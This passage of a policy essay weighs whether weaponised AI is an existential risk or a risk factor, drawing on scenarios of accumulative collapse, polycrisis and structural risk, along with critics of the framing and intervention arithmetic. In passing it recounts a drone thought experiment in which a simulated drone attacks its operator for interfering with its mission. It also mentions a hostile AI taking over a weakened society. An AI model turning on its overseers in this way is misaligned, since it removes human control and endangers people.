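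Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. Fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Hackers have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids.

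Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, weakened financial markets crash, and riots spread. Earlier disinformation makes people distrust the authorities who are trying to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars in which armies may use AI without legal limits.

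Weaponised AI plays several parts in this story, but none of them looks existential in isolation. An invented model shows how such harms could still add up. Let *R* stand for a society's resilience, and suppose the chance that some shock overwhelms it in a given year is:

P(collapse) = e^(−*R*)

At *R* = 9, the chance is about 0.012% a year. If seven harms each lower *R* by one, the first raises the yearly chance to 0.034%, which few governments would notice, and the seventh raises it from 5% to 13.5%. Each harm reduces resilience by the same amount, but the seventh adds about 400 times as much risk as the first because the other six have already lowered *R*. Anyone who assessed each harm separately in a healthy society would call all seven minor.

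The conflict with Ord may be smaller than it seems. A defender of Ord's definition could say that the decisive moment came when resilience fell too low to recover, even if nobody noticed at the time. Kasirzadeh also points out that Ord contrasts the sudden arrival of nuclear weapons with the slow build-up of climate change, so he accepts that dangers can grow gradually.

A more serious problem is showing that the collapse would be "unrecoverable". The perfect storm ends with the potential for irreversible collapse, but it gives no reason why the survivors would never rebuild. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. Covid-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but little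 evidence that the damage would be permanent, because economies recovered and the connections that spread the disease also carried vaccines.

The model above also allows resilience only to fall. Real societies repair some of the damage, so a fair test of the hypothesis would have to compare how fast they repair it with how fast the harm occurs.

### Interacting crises and structural risk

Adam Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a related view into three claims, which makes it easier to see where it could fail. The claims are that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these harms will make one another much worse, and that together they will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The claim about interaction can be written as:

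harm(A and B together) > harm(A alone) + harm(B alone)

Besides weapons, the possible harms from AI include cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, expects these harms to interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. A government that must constantly deal with small groups using AI-assisted weapons has less money and attention for other problems. At its peaks, Covid-19 left Britain's health service with little spare capacity. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problems are, and rich people who can retreat to private hospitals and gated communities have less reason to fix them.

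Unlike the perfect storm, this account does not have to end in destruction. Bales describes how a few people might use autonomous armies and surveillance to gain lasting control, or how competing companies and governments might hand more and more decisions to AI until nobody could steer the result. A society weakened in these ways would also be easier for a hostile AI system to take over, so an indirect pathway could lead to a direct one. Bales mentions greater vulnerability to nuclear war and pandemics only in a footnote.

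Bales argues only that all this is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is likely, and deliberately concentrates on cases where AI does more harm than good. But harms can also offset each other, as in Bales's example of a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation, which prevents other harms. So whether the inequality holds is a question of fact, and the answer could differ between pairs of harms.

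Work on structural risk examines the earlier conditions that make harm more likely. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) begins with a US Air Force colonel who told a conference in May 2023 about a simulated drone that attacked its operator for interfering with its mission. The story spread around the world, and the next day the Air Force explained that it was only a thought experiment. Most people who heard the story worried about the drone, but someone studying structural risk would ask why an air force might deploy such a drone before it was ready, and might find that it was responding to a rival's progress.

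Kilian distinguishes between social conditions that make AI more dangerous, AI systems that change social conditions, and feedback loops between the two. Such a loop can quickly remove a limit on warfare, as happened with submarines. Before the First World War, governments considered unrestricted submarine attacks on merchant ships unthinkable. According to Kilian, once one side began these attacks, the other followed, and the practice helped bring the United States into the war. If fully autonomous weapons followed the same course, current restraint in using them would be weak evidence of future restraint.

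However, some researchers Kilian cites regard most AI risks as structural. A category that broad is useful for finding overlooked causes, but not for deciding whether weaponised AI deserves its own label.

### What evidence could refute the accumulative view?

A theory about damage that builds up unseen can easily fit any evidence, because its supporters can treat a collapse of civilisation as confirmation and explain the lack of one by saying the tipping point may not have been reached yet.

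Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a financial crisis. For decades, deregulation allowed banks to hold less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures did not expose the weakness or lead to stricter rules. The banking system looked robust until it was close to failing. Similarly, decades without a collapse would not show that societies were coping well with AI.

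Supporters of the theory therefore need to say what they expect to see before a collapse. Since the financial crisis, central banks have relied on stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could still meet its obligations after a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests developing similar measures of how vulnerable social systems are to AI. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring of critical thresholds and for computer simulations of how the harms interact.

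Several findings would count against the theory. Systems near a tipping point often recover more slowly from small disturbances, so if engineers restored power just as quickly after each new cyberattack, that would suggest electricity supplies were not becoming more fragile. Researchers could also compare countries that suffer both a blackout and a disinformation campaign with countries that suffer only one. If the two together did no more damage than the sum of what each does alone, that pair of harms would not be interacting in the way Bales fears.

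The cases so far are mixed. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours in 2015, and Romania held a new presidential election within six months of the annulled one, but Sudan's grid has kept deteriorating under repeated attack. Each case involves a single country, so they provide little evidence about the resilience of the world as a whole. Researchers can test whether small harms can weaken civilisation, but they mostly can't test whether the result would be permanent, because no stress test could show whether the survivors of a global collapse would rebuild.

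### People who are being killed now

Some critics think the word "existential" does more harm than good. Most of the damage from military AI falls far below any global threshold. It would take more than 6,000 strikes as deadly as the one on the school in Minab to reach a million deaths. Calling the technology an existential risk may imply that the deaths at Minab matter mainly as a warning of something larger.

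*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* names several people who hold some version of this view about AI in general. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru regards talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says such talk draws attention from things that matter now. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather focus on known problems, such as biased systems and loss of privacy. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use talk of distant dangers to look responsible while they neglect present ones. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*.

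*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* questions whether existential risk should come first for people in the global South, where disinformation already does serious damage. It also reports a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers. The Lords added that catastrophic risks were less likely than immediate ones but nobody could rule them out.

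Most of these critics have superintelligent machines in mind, and some of their reasons support concern about weapons. The *Nature* editorial argues that talk of doom encourages nations to race for better AI, and that the race makes a catastrophic conflict with AI-powered weapons more likely. Anyone who believes this already accepts that military AI can be a risk factor. The editorial's objection to how people talk about the danger does not challenge the causal chains.

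*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds only weak evidence that existential warnings distract from AI's present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while the warnings were in the news. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the growth, and probably for many of the warnings too. More money for AI could also pay for work on those harms. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the slaughterbots film, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute.

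*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the objection in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers published their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

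This is good evidence that one worry does not simply push out another. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Participants could worry about everything at once, whereas a parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The participants also came from the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme in Zurich. People in countries where AI helps to select targets may react differently.

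Even if the label "existential risk" does not distract people, it may fail to motivate them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. A campaigner could therefore avoid the term and still believe the danger is real.

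Most of the expected deaths may come from rare events, so the size of typical harms is not a good argument against the label either. Suppose errors in AI targeting kill 10,000 people a year until 2100, or about 740,000 in total. Suppose also that military AI adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a war that kills a billion people, which adds one million expected deaths. On these invented figures the two problems are of similar size, even if we ignore future generations. But it is reasonable to give some weight to the fact that the targeting errors would kill people every year, while the added risk is a guess about a war that will probably never happen.

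### Three separate questions

Much of the dispute comes from running three questions together:

- Could weaponised AI be sufficient for an existential catastrophe?
- Does it raise the probability of one?
- Is it a good place to intervene?

A cause is "sufficient" here if no other major hazard, such as nuclear weapons or a pathogen, has to do the final damage. No cause is sufficient in the strict sense, since even an asteroid is catastrophic only if Earth is in its path and people cannot deflect it.

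| Chain | Could weaponised AI be sufficient? | Does it raise the probability? | Where could someone intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war after a false alarm or bad advice | No | It could raise or lower it | Longer decision times |
| Great-power war | No | It could raise or lower it | Crisis channels; no automatic retaliation |
| Unsafe AI after an arms race | No; a system out of control would do the damage | Probably, if deadlines cut testing | Testing that deadlines cannot override |
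| Drone swarms | For mass killing, perhaps; for extinction, hardly | Very slightly | Limits on numbers and range |
| Engineered pandemic | No | Probably, if models give attackers real help | Safeguards on models; vaccines |
| Spreading state failure | No | Slightly | Spare transformers; secure payment systems |
| Permanent world dictatorship | Possibly | Yes, from a low starting point | No single person in control of military AI |

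Only the dictatorship chain gives much support to calling weaponised AI an existential risk in its own right. Even there, people would have to seize power in one country and then extend it to every other. In most of the other chains, weaponised AI is more accurately called a risk factor, and in the nuclear and great-power chains AI might turn out to protect people.

The table also shows why people who disagree about whether to call weaponised AI an existential risk in its own right can agree about policy: the best intervention need not involve the AI. Someone who thinks AI could never be sufficient for catastrophe might still want longer decision times, because these would help after any false alarm, including one from an old radar.

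### When a factor deserves more effort than a risk

The benefit of a project depends on how much danger a factor or risk contributes and on how much of that contribution the project can remove:

reduction in risk = contribution × share removed

Suppose an existential risk contributes one percentage point of risk, but is so hard to reduce that $100 million removes only 0.5% of it, or 0.005 percentage points. Suppose a risk factor contributes only 0.3 percentage points, but the same sum removes 5% of it, or 0.015 percentage points. Spending the money on the risk factor then reduces risk three times as much, even though the factor contributes less than a third as much risk.

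Neglected problems often offer such opportunities, because the first people to work on them can take the easiest steps. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's example of the Biological Weapons Convention, which had an annual budget of only $1.4 million, less than an average McDonald's restaurant's. Founders Pledge thinks the strategic dangers of military AI are neglected too, because most large organisations in the field focus on humanitarian harm.

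It advises donors to fund research on those dangers and confidence-building measures, which are practical steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other. It suggests starting with the few states most likely to build and use autonomous weapons, perhaps through talks between two of them, and describes a legally binding ban as harder to achieve. The planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents fits this advice. The decision in Geneva in November 2026 to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons makes a ban seem slightly more likely, but the United States and Russia still oppose one.

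The two approaches also protect different people. A crisis channel might stop a naval clash from becoming a nuclear war, but it would not have protected the children in Minab. A ban on weapons that target people could save civilians in ordinary wars but have little effect on nuclear warning systems. A donor who cares most about present victims and one who cares most about human survival could therefore fund different projects even if they agreed on the facts.

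A factor can contribute a lot to existential risk and still be a poor target for intervention. Great-power rivalry may contribute more than any single weapon, but no foundation can end it. Smaller, more specific factors may be easier to change, such as a warning system that leaves a president six minutes to decide how to respond.

Dangers that build up through many decisions are especially easy to miss. Vredenburgh points out that a precautionary rule can give opposite answers depending on whether it applies to one decision or to the whole series. Suppose an army considers a hundred AI systems, each of which would add 0.01 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If it reviews them separately, it may reasonably approve every one, even though together they would add a full percentage point. To avoid this, someone would have to set a limit on the total risk from all hundred systems before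 the army approved the first.
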